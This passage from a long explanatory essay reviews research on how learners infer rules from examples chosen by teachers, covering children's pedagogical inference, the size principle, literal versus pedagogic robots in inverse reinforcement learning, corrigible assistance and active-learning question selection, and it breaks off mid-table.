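A teacher who knew about the light could either stop after the squeak, leaving the child 50% sure there is a light, or show both, leaving the child certain. With α = 1, the teacher stops after the squeak a third of the time and shows both two-thirds of the time. If there is no light, the teacher always stops after the squeak. A child who knows this and is shown only the squeak should lower the chance of a light from 50% to 25%. Further rounds of the calculation lower it to 17%, then 12.5%, and on towards zero.

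Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this prediction on 85 preschoolers. Their toy could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection, none of which was obvious from looking at it. For 25 of the children, an experimenter announced that she would show how her toy worked and demonstrated the squeak twice. For another 20, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her set off the squeak, apparently by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to play with the toy and find out how it worked.

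Children who had received the full lesson found an average of 0.72 of the three remaining functions, compared with 1.15 to 1.3 in the other groups. They tried fewer kinds of action and spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, versus 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because its demonstration was identical to the full lesson's. But Bonawitz and colleagues tested the full lesson against the other three groups together, so the evidence that it differed from any single group is weaker.

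The children's inference was reasonable, but it was wrong because the toy had three functions the teacher had left out. A learner should draw this kind of conclusion only if the teacher knows the whole answer, is trying to convey it, and has had the chance to finish.

The inference also requires that the teacher chose the examples for a similar learner. In a second experiment, children explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after one given to an adult. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a teacher picks examples to suit what the listener already knows. A child can assume that another child knows about as much as they do. An adult may already know about the other functions, so the child can infer little from the teacher not mentioning them.

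### Working out how the examples came about

Learners often have to guess how somebody chose the examples. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz studied this in infants about 15 months old (*Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, 2010). An experimenter took blue balls out of a transparent-fronted box of blue and yellow balls and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then handed the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it.

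Three blue balls in a row are no surprise if most of the balls in the box are blue. If most are yellow, the experimenter was probably choosing blue ones on purpose, perhaps because only those squeak. Gweon and colleagues express this as a ratio:

L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

L is the probability of the draw if every ball squeaks, divided by its probability if only the blue ones do. β is the share of blue balls in the box, and n is the number of balls taken out. α, which had a different meaning earlier, is now the learner's prior belief that the experimenter was picking from the squeaking balls rather than the whole box. If every ball squeaks, both ways of picking give n blue balls with probability βⁿ. If only the blue balls squeak, picking from the squeaking balls always gives blue ones, while picking from the whole box gives n blue balls with probability βⁿ. A low L means the yellow ball probably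 doesn't squeak. When α is 1, L equals βⁿ, which is the size principle again.

| Balls in the box | How the blue balls came out | L | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blue, 4 yellow | Experimenter took three | 0.59 | 80% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter took one | 0.40 | 82% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter took two | 0.12 | 47% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter took three | 0.03 | 33% and 38% (two groups) |
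| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Three fell out of the shaken box | 1.00 | 76% |

The first four rows assume α = 0.5, and the last assumes α = 0, since shaking a box can't select for squeaking balls. Infants who saw three blue balls also saw more squeezing than infants who saw one. To rule out the extra squeezing as the explanation, the experimenter squeezed a single ball six times for another group, and 82% of those infants still squeezed the yellow ball.

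The results rule out that infants always assume weak sampling, which would have made them squeeze the yellow ball equally often in every condition. They don't settle whether infants work out the sampling process from the draw or assume that people choose on purpose, because both accounts fit the data well. The groups were also small, with around 15 to 17 infants each. In the shaken-box condition, the experimenter added that the next ball would be the infant's, which she had not said when she took the three balls out by hand, so the two conditions differed in more than how the balls came out.

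Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, object that the model includes an arbitrary handful of possibilities. For example, an infant might also wonder how the experimenter chose the yellow ball, and expect it to squeak if she had been handing out squeaking balls all along. Davis and Marcus count at least 7,560 reasonable models of the task. This weakens the case for this particular model, since a good fit is weaker evidence when there were thousands of models to choose from. It does less to undermine the finding that infants treated the same three squeaking balls differently depending on the box they came from.

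Children reason similarly about what people like. Gweon and colleagues cite earlier work in which preschoolers watched someone pull toys from a box. The children inferred a preference for that kind of toy only when the toys were not a representative sample of the box.

### Differences between people

Group averages can hide large differences in how individuals interpret examples. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012) asked people to judge, in simple tasks, how far a category extended along one dimension. Most people's answers fitted a mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the proportions varied greatly from person to person and also shifted with the structure of the available information.

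A mixture could help explain why the effect in Lewis and Frank's replications was smaller than the size principle predicts. If a learner thinks each example is equally likely to have been drawn from the wugs alone or from all 30 objects on the screen, one red example has a probability of 0.117 under the narrow meaning and 0.05 under the broad one. That is a ratio of 2.3 instead of 3, and with three examples the ratio is about 13 instead of 27. A learner who leans further towards weak sampling would get even less evidence for the narrow meaning from the same examples. A teacher who relies on learners to notice what the examples have in common will therefore succeed with only some of them.

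### The "suspicious coincidence" dispute

The size principle also predicts that people will generalise more narrowly from three similar examples than from one. If "fep" meant any dog, it would be odd for the first three examples to all be dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, argue that people learn words by weighing such coincidences, and found the predicted narrowing in experiments with adults and children.

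Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) questioned this explanation. They found the narrowing when people saw all three examples together, but when the examples appeared one at a time, people gave slightly broader answers after three than after one. Showing six examples in sequence made no significant difference, although under the size principle doubling the number of examples should square the odds, from 27 to 1 to 729 to 1. Spencer and colleagues argued that seeing similar objects side by side draws attention to what they share and makes it easier to remember. On that account, people could generalise narrowly without reasoning about how anyone chose the examples.

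Lewis and Frank (2018) replied in *Still Suspicious* with 12 experiments on 600 participants, which reproduced both sets of results. The two research groups had used different trial orders as well as different timing, and the order mattered most. The narrowing effect was large (d between 1.10 and 1.43) in the six experiments where people saw single examples first, even when examples appeared one at a time. In the six where people saw sets of three first, d was between −0.43 and 0.02. People who had already seen three dalmatians gave narrow answers for a single dalmatian too. Lewis and Frank suggest that these people did not treat the single example as the only one they had seen.

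Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed the data from the 12 experiments and found that people generalised more broadly when examples came one at a time and when there were fewer of them. In the first block of trials, neither effect depended on the other. Caplan proposes a model in which learners build up a word's meaning from the features they notice. Features that appear in several objects at once gain weight, so seeing three dalmatians together makes spots part of the meaning. The model produces this narrower generalisation without any calculation about how the examples were sampled.

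The narrowing effect has therefore survived the dispute, but it is weak evidence that people reason about where examples come from, because a simpler process could also produce it. Experiments that keep the examples fixed and change only their source are better evidence. Caplan's model works from the objects' features and timing, so it has no obvious way to explain why people would draw narrower conclusions from the same three widgets when told that a teacher chose them.

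### Three formal replies

The same calculation applies to an assistant learning a user's preferences. Suppose a log holds 15 replies, five formal and ten casual. The user has approved three, all formal. The assistant starts with even odds between a user who accepts only formal replies and one who accepts any tone.

If the user picked three formal replies from the log as examples of acceptable ones, the evidence favors "formal only" by 27 to 1, and the assistant can be 96% confident in it. If the assistant picked the three replies and the user approved them, a user who accepts any tone would have approved them too, so the evidence is 1 to 1 and the confidence stays at 50%. Thirty more approvals of formal replies would not change this, but the user's verdict on one casual reply would show whether they accept only formal replies or any tone.

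The assistant may not know whether the user looked for good examples or rated whichever three replies came up. Gweon and colleagues' formula covers this case, with β as the share of formal replies in the log. If the two ways of picking are equally likely, three formal approvals count 14 to 1, which still gives 93% confidence. The strength of the evidence depends much more on what the user had to choose from. If 90% of the replies in the log were formal, three formal picks would count less than 1.4 to 1 even if the user had looked for good examples, just as three blue balls are weak evidence when they come from a mostly blue box.

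The size principle does not identify which shared feature matters, so three formal replies that are also short support a rule about length as well as one about formality. A user who was deliberately teaching the assistant would vary everything except formality, perhaps by choosing a short reply, a long one and one with bullet points, but a user who picked three favourites may not have thought to do this. The assistant also shouldn't conclude that the user has no other requirements just because the examples don't illustrate any, unless the user set out to show everything that mattered and had time to finish.

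The assistant's worst mistake would be to treat examples it chose as if the user had chosen them. An assistant that tends to write formally will mostly ask about formal replies, and a user who accepts any tone will approve them. If the assistant treats these approvals as strong sampling, it will be 96% confident in "formal only" after three of them, even though they are no evidence for it. It will then have even less reason to try a casual reply, the only kind of example that could correct it.

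## Demonstrations meant to teach, and how literally to read them

A person can also teach by carrying out a task while the learner watches. For example, a user might write a sample reply for the assistant to learn from. If the reply has no bullet points, the user may dislike them, or this answer may not have needed any. How much the assistant should infer from the sample depends on whether the user was trying to teach it something or was only answering the question.

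### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.) Most versions apply the choice formula for comparisons to every step a person takes:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and R is a candidate reward function. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect under R from taking a and then acting as well as possible. The learner multiplies the probabilities of all the steps to find how likely the whole demonstration is under each candidate, then applies Bayes' theorem.

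Suppose a person can reach a goal worth 10 points by two equally long routes, one of which crosses an orange tile. The learner thinks orange tiles are equally likely to be safe or to carry a 2-point penalty. If orange is safe, the person takes each route half the time. If it carries the penalty, the orange route is worth only 8 points, and with β = 1 the person takes it 12% of the time. Seeing the person cross the orange tile raises the learner's confidence that orange is safe from 50% to 81%. Seeing the person go round it lowers that confidence only to 36%, because someone who knew orange was safe would still go round half the time.

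This calculation assumes that the person cares only about the reward and ignores that somebody is learning from them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) object that this assumption rules out a lot of useful teaching. For instance, making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A teacher would also show the robot where to find the spare supplies and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

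### Showing and doing

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. They recruited 60 people for each of two experiments and split them into a group that did a task and a group that showed it to a partner.

In the first experiment, participants moved across a grid with three possible goals. The doing group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The showing group's bonus depended on the performance of a partner who did the same task and saw their moves but didn't know the goal. For one of the goals, going right and then up took as many steps as going up and then right, but someone who set off to the right could have been heading for a different goal. The showing group took the clearer kind of route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, against 1.05 for the doing group. They did so even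 though every route ended at the goal and so eventually revealed it.

The difference is clear, but 1.82 out of 3 is only 61% of trials, so people trying to show the goal often took a route that did not count as the clearer one. They also swerved more when the goal was in the lower right corner, which the researchers' model of teaching had not predicted. They may have been signaling that they were heading straight for it.

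The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the yellow goal earned 10 points. Everyone knew which colours were safe. The showing group also knew that another person would watch their path and then have to apply what they learned to a different grid.

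The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the doing group. The two groups won about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. People might teach differently if each detour carried a penalty.

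Randomness alone doesn't explain the showing group's detours. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) fitted two models to each person's moves. In the first, people plan only for points, with some randomness, while in the second they also plan for what an observer will come to believe. The second model fitted the showing group significantly better but didn't significantly improve the fit for the doing group.

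In the 2016 paper, Ho and colleagues also fed the recorded paths to a standard algorithm that searches for the tile values that make the observed steps most probable. Although the algorithm assumes that the person is only doing the task, it recovered the true values better from the showing paths. This fits the orange-tile calculation, because crossing a coloured tile is strong evidence that it is safe, whatever the person's reason, and the showing group crossed more colours. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching demonstrations even when it treats them as ordinary ones.

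### Literal and pedagogic readings

The learner might do better still by assuming that the person is teaching, but *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the risk of doing so. In its example, a robot is allowed on the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. The robot watches a person who could take either.

They define two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

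- A literal person acts only on the goal. If walking on the grass is fine, this person uses the grass and the pavement equally often.
- A literal robot assumes that the person is literal.
- A pedagogic person acts so as to inform a literal robot. If walking on the grass is fine, this person always does so.
- A pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic. Other researchers call it a pragmatic robot.

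Suppose the robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability to one in three. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher who knew that grass was allowed would have walked on it. If grass is allowed and the person was literal, the pedagogic robot is now certain of something false. A literal robot watching a pedagogic person makes a milder mistake. It correctly leans towards "keep off the grass", but with 67% confidence when it could have been certain.

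The table below shows the results for all four pairings, assuming grass is allowed half the time. The error is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability the robot assigns to the truth, so a probability of one in three gives an error of 0.44.

| Person | Robot | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

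Milli and Dragan prove that the pairings come in this order, allowing for ties, in every task where the person and the robot want the same outcome. Let U(H, R) be the payoff when person H works with robot R, with the subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. The proof takes three lines:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic person by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.
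3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is by definition the best response to H₀.

A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer. That is correct for the worst case, because both robots do worst with a literal person, and with such a person the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one. But a designer chooses only the robot, not the person, and the proof doesn't establish which robot does better on average over the people it will meet. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average error if more than 60% of people are pedagogic.

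### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both readings on the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had recorded. The robot had to infer which of the eight reward functions was the true one. Their model of the pedagogic person came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). In that model, the person wants points and also gets a bonus whenever a literal observer's belief in the true reward function rises.

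With simulated people who behaved exactly as the models predict, the pedagogic robot did best with pedagogic people, as the proof implies. With real people, the literal robot did better with both groups. Its lead was not statistically significant for people who were trying to teach, so the safest conclusion is that it did at least as well with them. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the first line holds only if the pedagogic robot responds in the best possible way to the people it meets, and this robot was responding to a model of them.

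Milli and Dragan suggest that some of the people asked to teach behaved literally. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal one for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group, while the literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the other group. They then simulated a teaching group in which 70.0% of people were pedagogic and the rest literal. The pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

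This explains only part of the result, because even after losing ten points the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan see this as the stronger argument for the literal reading, since it worked better when teachers deviated in ways the designers had not foreseen. However, the evidence comes from one small grid and about 30 teachers, and a better model of teaching might change the result.

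To give the robot a more accurate model of people, Milli and Dragan tried one in which each step is pedagogic with some probability and literal otherwise. It fitted the teaching group far better than either pure model, but the robot did no better with it. They argue that a model can be better for predicting what people do but worse for inferring what they want, and they prove with a small example that this is possible.

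Their example can be retold with two types of user, A and B, and three replies. Type A users chose reply 1 twice and reply 2 once, while type B users chose reply 2 twice and reply 3 four times. Model 1 correctly gives type B users a one-third probability of choosing reply 2 and a two-thirds probability of choosing reply 3. Model 2 swaps these probabilities. Both models describe type A correctly, and model 1 gives the nine choices four times the probability that model 2 does.

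Replies 1 and 3 reveal the user's type under either model, so only reply 2 tests the inference. Under model 1, both types choose reply 2 equally often, so a learner that starts at even odds stays at even odds. Under model 2, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of type B. Two of the three users who chose reply 2 were type B, so model 2 gives the better inference even though it is the less accurate model.

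The example works only because the learner's starting odds are also wrong. Six of the nine choices came from type B, so a learner should start with odds of 2 to 1 in favor of that type. With those odds, model 1 gives the right answer and model 2 overshoots. A better model of people can therefore make inference worse if it removes an error that was cancelling another one. Milli and Dragan don't show that this happened with the real demonstrations.

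People seem to gain a little from reading demonstrations as teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues showed the recorded paths to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high for paths from the showing group as for paths from the doing group. They were 1.14 times as high when participants were told that the person was trying to show them the colours. The effect of being told this did not differ significantly between the two groups' paths, so there was no sign that wrongly expecting a teacher did harm.

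Ho and colleagues report a similar pattern for simulated learners given the same paths, whereas Milli and Dragan found no benefit from the pedagogic reading. The findings may differ because the two groups scored learners differently. Ho and colleagues measured how much probability a learner assigned to the right answer for each colour, while Milli and Dragan counted how often the learner's best guess was right for all three colours. In both analyses, whether the person was trying to teach mattered more than how the learner read the path.

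### The case for expecting a teacher

The argument for treating demonstrations as teaching starts from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither has to be added as a separate goal.

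A small example shows that acting as an expert would is not always the person's best strategy. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. A literal robot would conclude that a paperclip is worth between 0 and 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot concludes that the two items are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

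Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach. In simulations on 500 reward functions, a literal robot learned more from instructive demonstrations than from expert ones. But these results support teaching more than the pedagogic reading. In the paperclip example, a pedagogic robot that saw the person make one of each would infer that the paperclip value is between about 0.45 and 0.55. It would still make 50 of each, so the whole gain in this example comes from the person's teaching.

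Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, give a case where how the robot interprets the person's actions does matter. A person wants soup, but the robot helping in the kitchen starts out believing the person wants salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A pedagogic person who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pedagogic robot concludes that the goal is soup and helps finish it. A literal robot that sees the same actions fails to work out the recipe.

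With four possible recipes and β = 5, the team made the right meal 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot expected it, but only 46% when both were literal. With an erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. These simulations change the person and the robot together, so they don't test what happens when the robot misjudges the person. To a robot that expects teaching, someone who waited because the phone rang would have looked the same as someone who waited on purpose.

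A signal can also be read in more than one way. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who signals a robot with a red button and a blue button. The two could agree that red means "fetch the red object", but the opposite convention would work equally well if both followed it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and the robot would have to settle on the same one.

Computing these joint strategies was at first practical only for tiny problems, because the robot had to consider every rule the person might follow for turning goals into actions. With four actions and ten possible recipes, there are more than a million such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by working out the person's best action directly from the robot's plan. The method also allows for people who make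 mistakes. In the larger games it could solve, the simulated person deliberately took worse actions when these were clearer signals, and the robot learned faster by treating them as signals.

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports that, in a simulation with artificial teachers and learners, a pragmatic learner did much better than a literal one even when the demonstrator wasn't teaching on purpose. With 100 demonstrations per goal and an ordinary demonstrator, a combined score for inferring and reaching goals was 0.15 for the literal learner and 0.52 for the pragmatic one. The pragmatic learner's score rose to 0.62 when the demonstrator taught on purpose. These results don't count against Milli and Dragan's ranking, because "pragmatic" has a different meaning here. This learner earns an extra reward for being able to predict its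 own goals, so its success doesn't show that it is safe to assume a person is teaching.

### Being able to correct the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to the argument that the literal reading is safer. They argue that a pedagogic robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over it even if its model of them is inaccurate.

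In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, with two blocks left to place. One possible shape, the square-sided one for short, needs both blocks at the side. The other, the tall one, needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block at the side. Someone who wants the square-sided shape has to do this, while a literal person who wants the tall shape does it half the time. For a literal robot, the move therefore favours the square-sided shape by 2 to 1. If b is the robot's initial confidence in that shape, its new confidence is

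2b / (1 + b)

When b is below one third, this comes to less than one half, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the person places the first block on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that they want the tall shape. So a person who wants the square-sided shape can't get it, whatever they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning the person can't correct it in time.

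A pedagogic robot takes a block placed at the side to mean that the person wants the square-sided shape, and a block placed on top to mean that they want the tall one. People who want the tall shape can signal this clearly by starting on top, which is as good a first move for them as any other. Either person then gets the right shape, whatever prior the robot started with.

The drawback of a pedagogic robot is that it misreads some people who don't use the signal. Suppose 20% of people want the square-sided shape, and the robot knows this. A literal robot builds the right shape 80% of the time, and teaching can't improve on that. A pedagogic robot succeeds every time with pedagogic people but only 60% of the time with literal ones, because it misreads half of those who want the tall shape. The pairings still follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the pedagogic robot succeeds more often overall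 if more than half of people use the signal. The literal robot always fails the 20% who want the square-sided shape, but people could learn to avoid the pedagogic robot's failures.

The signal also depends on people noticing a small advantage. Someone who wants the tall shape prefers to start on top only because a literal robot that sees a block at the side might mistakenly add another one there. In the 20% case, if a finished shape is worth 2 points, starting on top is worth an extra 0.44 points when the imagined robot makes many mistakes (β = 1) but only 0.07 when it makes few (β = 5). Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved their result for people who act on any advantage, however small, and tested it only by calculation, so whether real users would pick up the convention is still an open question.

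All of this assumes the person knows what they want. The online essay *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* argues that people often have only partial preferences, worked out for familiar situations. If someone says they want money and confirms it when asked, a robot that assumes they know their full reward function may take the answer as final. A robot that allowed for gaps would ask whether they would still want the money if they couldn't buy anything with it. A pedagogic reading could make this problem worse because it treats what a person leaves out as a deliberate choice.

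### Helping the person to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could make robots easier to teach instead of making them assume more about their teachers. This fits the finding that a literal learner already gains from good teaching, and it avoids the harm that results when a pedagogic robot learns from a literal person.

Mirenzi and Admoni's learner helps its teachers by correcting their estimates of what it knows. For example, a table-setting robot might show that it already knows the mug goes behind the plate, so that the next family member doesn't repeat the lesson. A simpler option is for the learner to summarise its beliefs without considering what the teacher thinks they are.

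In one study with human teachers, participants took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The learner ended up closer to the true reward function when it gave its teachers corrections than when it gave them summaries or said nothing. The participants' own lessons improved the learner more when it gave corrections than when it said nothing, but not more than when it gave summaries. The extra benefit over summaries may therefore have come largely from the simulated teacher, which incorporated each correction exactly as the learner predicted.

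## What learner-chosen questions find and what they miss

When a learner chooses its own questions, the person only needs to be able to answer them, not to teach well. The learner needs a way to tell which questions are informative, meaning that it expects the answers to change its beliefs about what the person wants. Researchers have measured this expected change in more than one way.

### Volume removal and information gain

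Suppose a learner keeps a list of candidate reward functions, each weighted by how plausible it is, with weights that add up to 1. After an answer, the learner multiplies every weight by the probability that a person with that reward function would have given that answer, so the total falls below 1. Under the rule called volume removal, the learner asks the question with the largest expected drop in the total. If the learner assigns probability p to the person picking the first of two options, the expected drop is 2p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.5, when p is 50%. The rule therefore favors questions whose answers the learner can't predict.

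Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule can favour a useless question. Suppose the assistant shows the user two identical replies and asks which is better. Whatever the user wants, they pick each one half the time, so either answer halves every weight. The total falls by 0.5, which is the best possible score. But the weights keep the same proportions, so the assistant learns nothing about what the user wants.

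Information gain avoids this by also counting how unsure the person would be:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true preference)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over everything they might want. If the two replies are identical, both terms are 1, so the gain is 0, the lowest possible score.

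The person's uncertainty also matters when the options differ only slightly, as when the merging car asks its passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour. Suppose the passenger's ideal speed is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 30, each mile per hour away from it reduces the reward by one point, and β = 1. A passenger who wants 28 would choose 25.1 over 24.9 only 55% of the time, but 28 over 22 more than 99% of the time.

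| Question | Volume removal | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical options | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 24.9 or 25.1 mph | 0.5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 22 or 28 mph | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score, while information gain scores the last about a hundred times as high as the second. The last few questions in the search for a length limit have the same weakness as the 24.9 or 25.1 question.

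In simulations of four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues' learner found the true reward function faster with information gain than with the other rule. They also tested both rules on people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task, and in the simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

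The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. It subtracts a penalty for the user's time from each question's gain and stops when no remaining question has a gain larger than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the car would ask about 22 and 28 but not about 24.9 and 25.1.

But the learner has to calculate both terms from its own model of the person. If the model is wrong, a question can look far more or less useful than it is.

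### Telling apart rules that fit the same examples

A learner's questions are especially useful when its training data fit several rules. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) call this problem task ambiguity in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. In their example, a classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles could be learning to sort by colour or by shape. Labelling one blue square would settle which, whereas more red squares would not help. Someone thinking only about shape may never notice that colour varied with it. The learner can still find the ambiguity, because its predictions become uncertain on blue squares.

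Tamkin and colleagues tested this with image classifiers that other researchers had trained on a large general collection of pictures. One task, Waterbirds, was to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs with artificially added backgrounds. In the training pool, 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background, so a classifier could do well using only the background. In the test pictures, only half the backgrounds matched.

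The classifier started with 40 labelled pictures and chose another 320 by uncertainty sampling. It ended up 11 percentage points more accurate than a classifier trained on randomly chosen pictures, and it matched that classifier's final accuracy with only a fifth as many labels. Most of the gain came from pictures of birds on the wrong background, where it was about 25 points more accurate. A random sample of 320 pictures would include only about 16 of these, and the classifier chose far more.

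Gains on three other tasks ranged from 1 point for predicting star ratings from product reviews to 9 points for identifying animals in wildlife-camera photographs. Tamkin and colleagues also made versions of Waterbirds with more mismatched backgrounds in the training pool. The advantage over random pictures shrank as mismatches became more common, which supports their view that the advantage came from resolving the ambiguity.

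The same networks without pretraining did no better, and sometimes worse, with pictures they chose than with random ones. On Waterbirds, an untrained network mostly chose pictures of birds on water, regardless of the kind of bird. This is probably because a classifier's uncertainty can't reflect whether the bird or the background matters until the classifier can tell the two apart. Tamkin and colleagues found that the pretrained networks separated these features much better. However, pretraining on everyday pictures did not help with tumours in tissue samples or land use in satellite images, where chosen examples worked no better than random ones and sometimes worse.

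These networks were small by current standards, and the later language-model trials by Melikidze and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues gave mixed results.

A learner that picks its queries from a fixed pool can't pick a blue square if the pool contains none. But an assistant that writes its own queries can create the missing case, such as a long reply without bullet points.

### Questions that stay uncertain

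Uncertainty sampling uses only the first term of the information-gain formula, so the learner can keep asking about something even when more answers won't help. Suppose the user's taste in jokes depends entirely on their mood. However many jokes the assistant asks about, it will still be only about 50% sure of the user's verdict on the next one, and it may keep asking about jokes instead of something it could learn.

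In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. They tried eight active-learning methods with five models on four datasets. No method reliably beat random selection, and some did worse.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on a whole pool of examples and recorded its confidence in each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples, the confidence started low and stayed low. Wrong labels were too rare to explain this. Many of these questions required outside knowledge or asked the model to read text in the picture, which it could not do. Others, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things, had several correct answers. The researchers call such groups collective outliers. The active learners picked many of them early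 and turned to easier examples only when the outliers began to run out.

When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly outliers, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is good evidence for the diagnosis but not a practical remedy, because the researchers needed labels for the whole pool to identify the outliers.

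One of the eight methods was based on information gain, which in principle should reject a question that nobody can answer consistently. But it estimated the gain by switching off random parts of the network and checking whether the network's answers changed. The answers changed a lot on the outliers, so the outliers looked informative.

Pretraining did not solve the problem either. One of the models had been pretrained on pictures paired with text, but it still did worse with active learning than with random examples on a small set of questions about sports. Tamkin and colleagues' results therefore don't mean that any pretrained model will choose examples well. Many of the questions here, unlike the bird pictures, did not have one correct answer that the model could learn.

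The datasets also left little room for any selection method to improve results. On one, a model that started with labels for half the pool improved by only two percentage points after getting all the remaining labels.

A person can often see at once that a question has no stable answer. The joke-teller's user could say "it depends on my mood" after the second joke. But a system that accepts only "yes", "no" or a choice between two options gives the user no way to say so.

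### Errors made with confidence

A learner can also fail to ask about cases it has wrong because it is sure it has them right. If the assistant is 99% sure that the user will accept a reply, its uncertainty about the answer is only 0.08 bits, so the information gain from asking can't be higher than that. A question about a reply it is 50% sure of could gain up to 1 bit. The assistant will therefore skip the first question, even if the answer would show that its belief is wrong.

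Researchers call these confident errors "unknown unknowns", and errors where the model was unsure "known unknowns". Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* notes that a model's confidence is correlated with its performance, so skipping confident cases usually makes sense. But a model can be confident and wrong about a rare kind of case, and uncertainty sampling gives the learner no reason to select those cases.

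*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a system for keeping advertisements off pages containing hate speech, which makes up less than 0.1% of the web. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, it would miss one of the roughly 20 hateful pages in a random sample of 20,000. Reviewers would have to read all 20,000 pages to find that one, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had flagged by mistake.

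Attenberg and colleagues paid people online to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. They earned up to 50 cents for each successful page, with higher payments for errors the classifier had made confidently. For comparison, student reviewers checked pages sampled evenly across the classifier's confidence levels.

| Classifier | Errors among pages people searched for | Errors among sampled pages |
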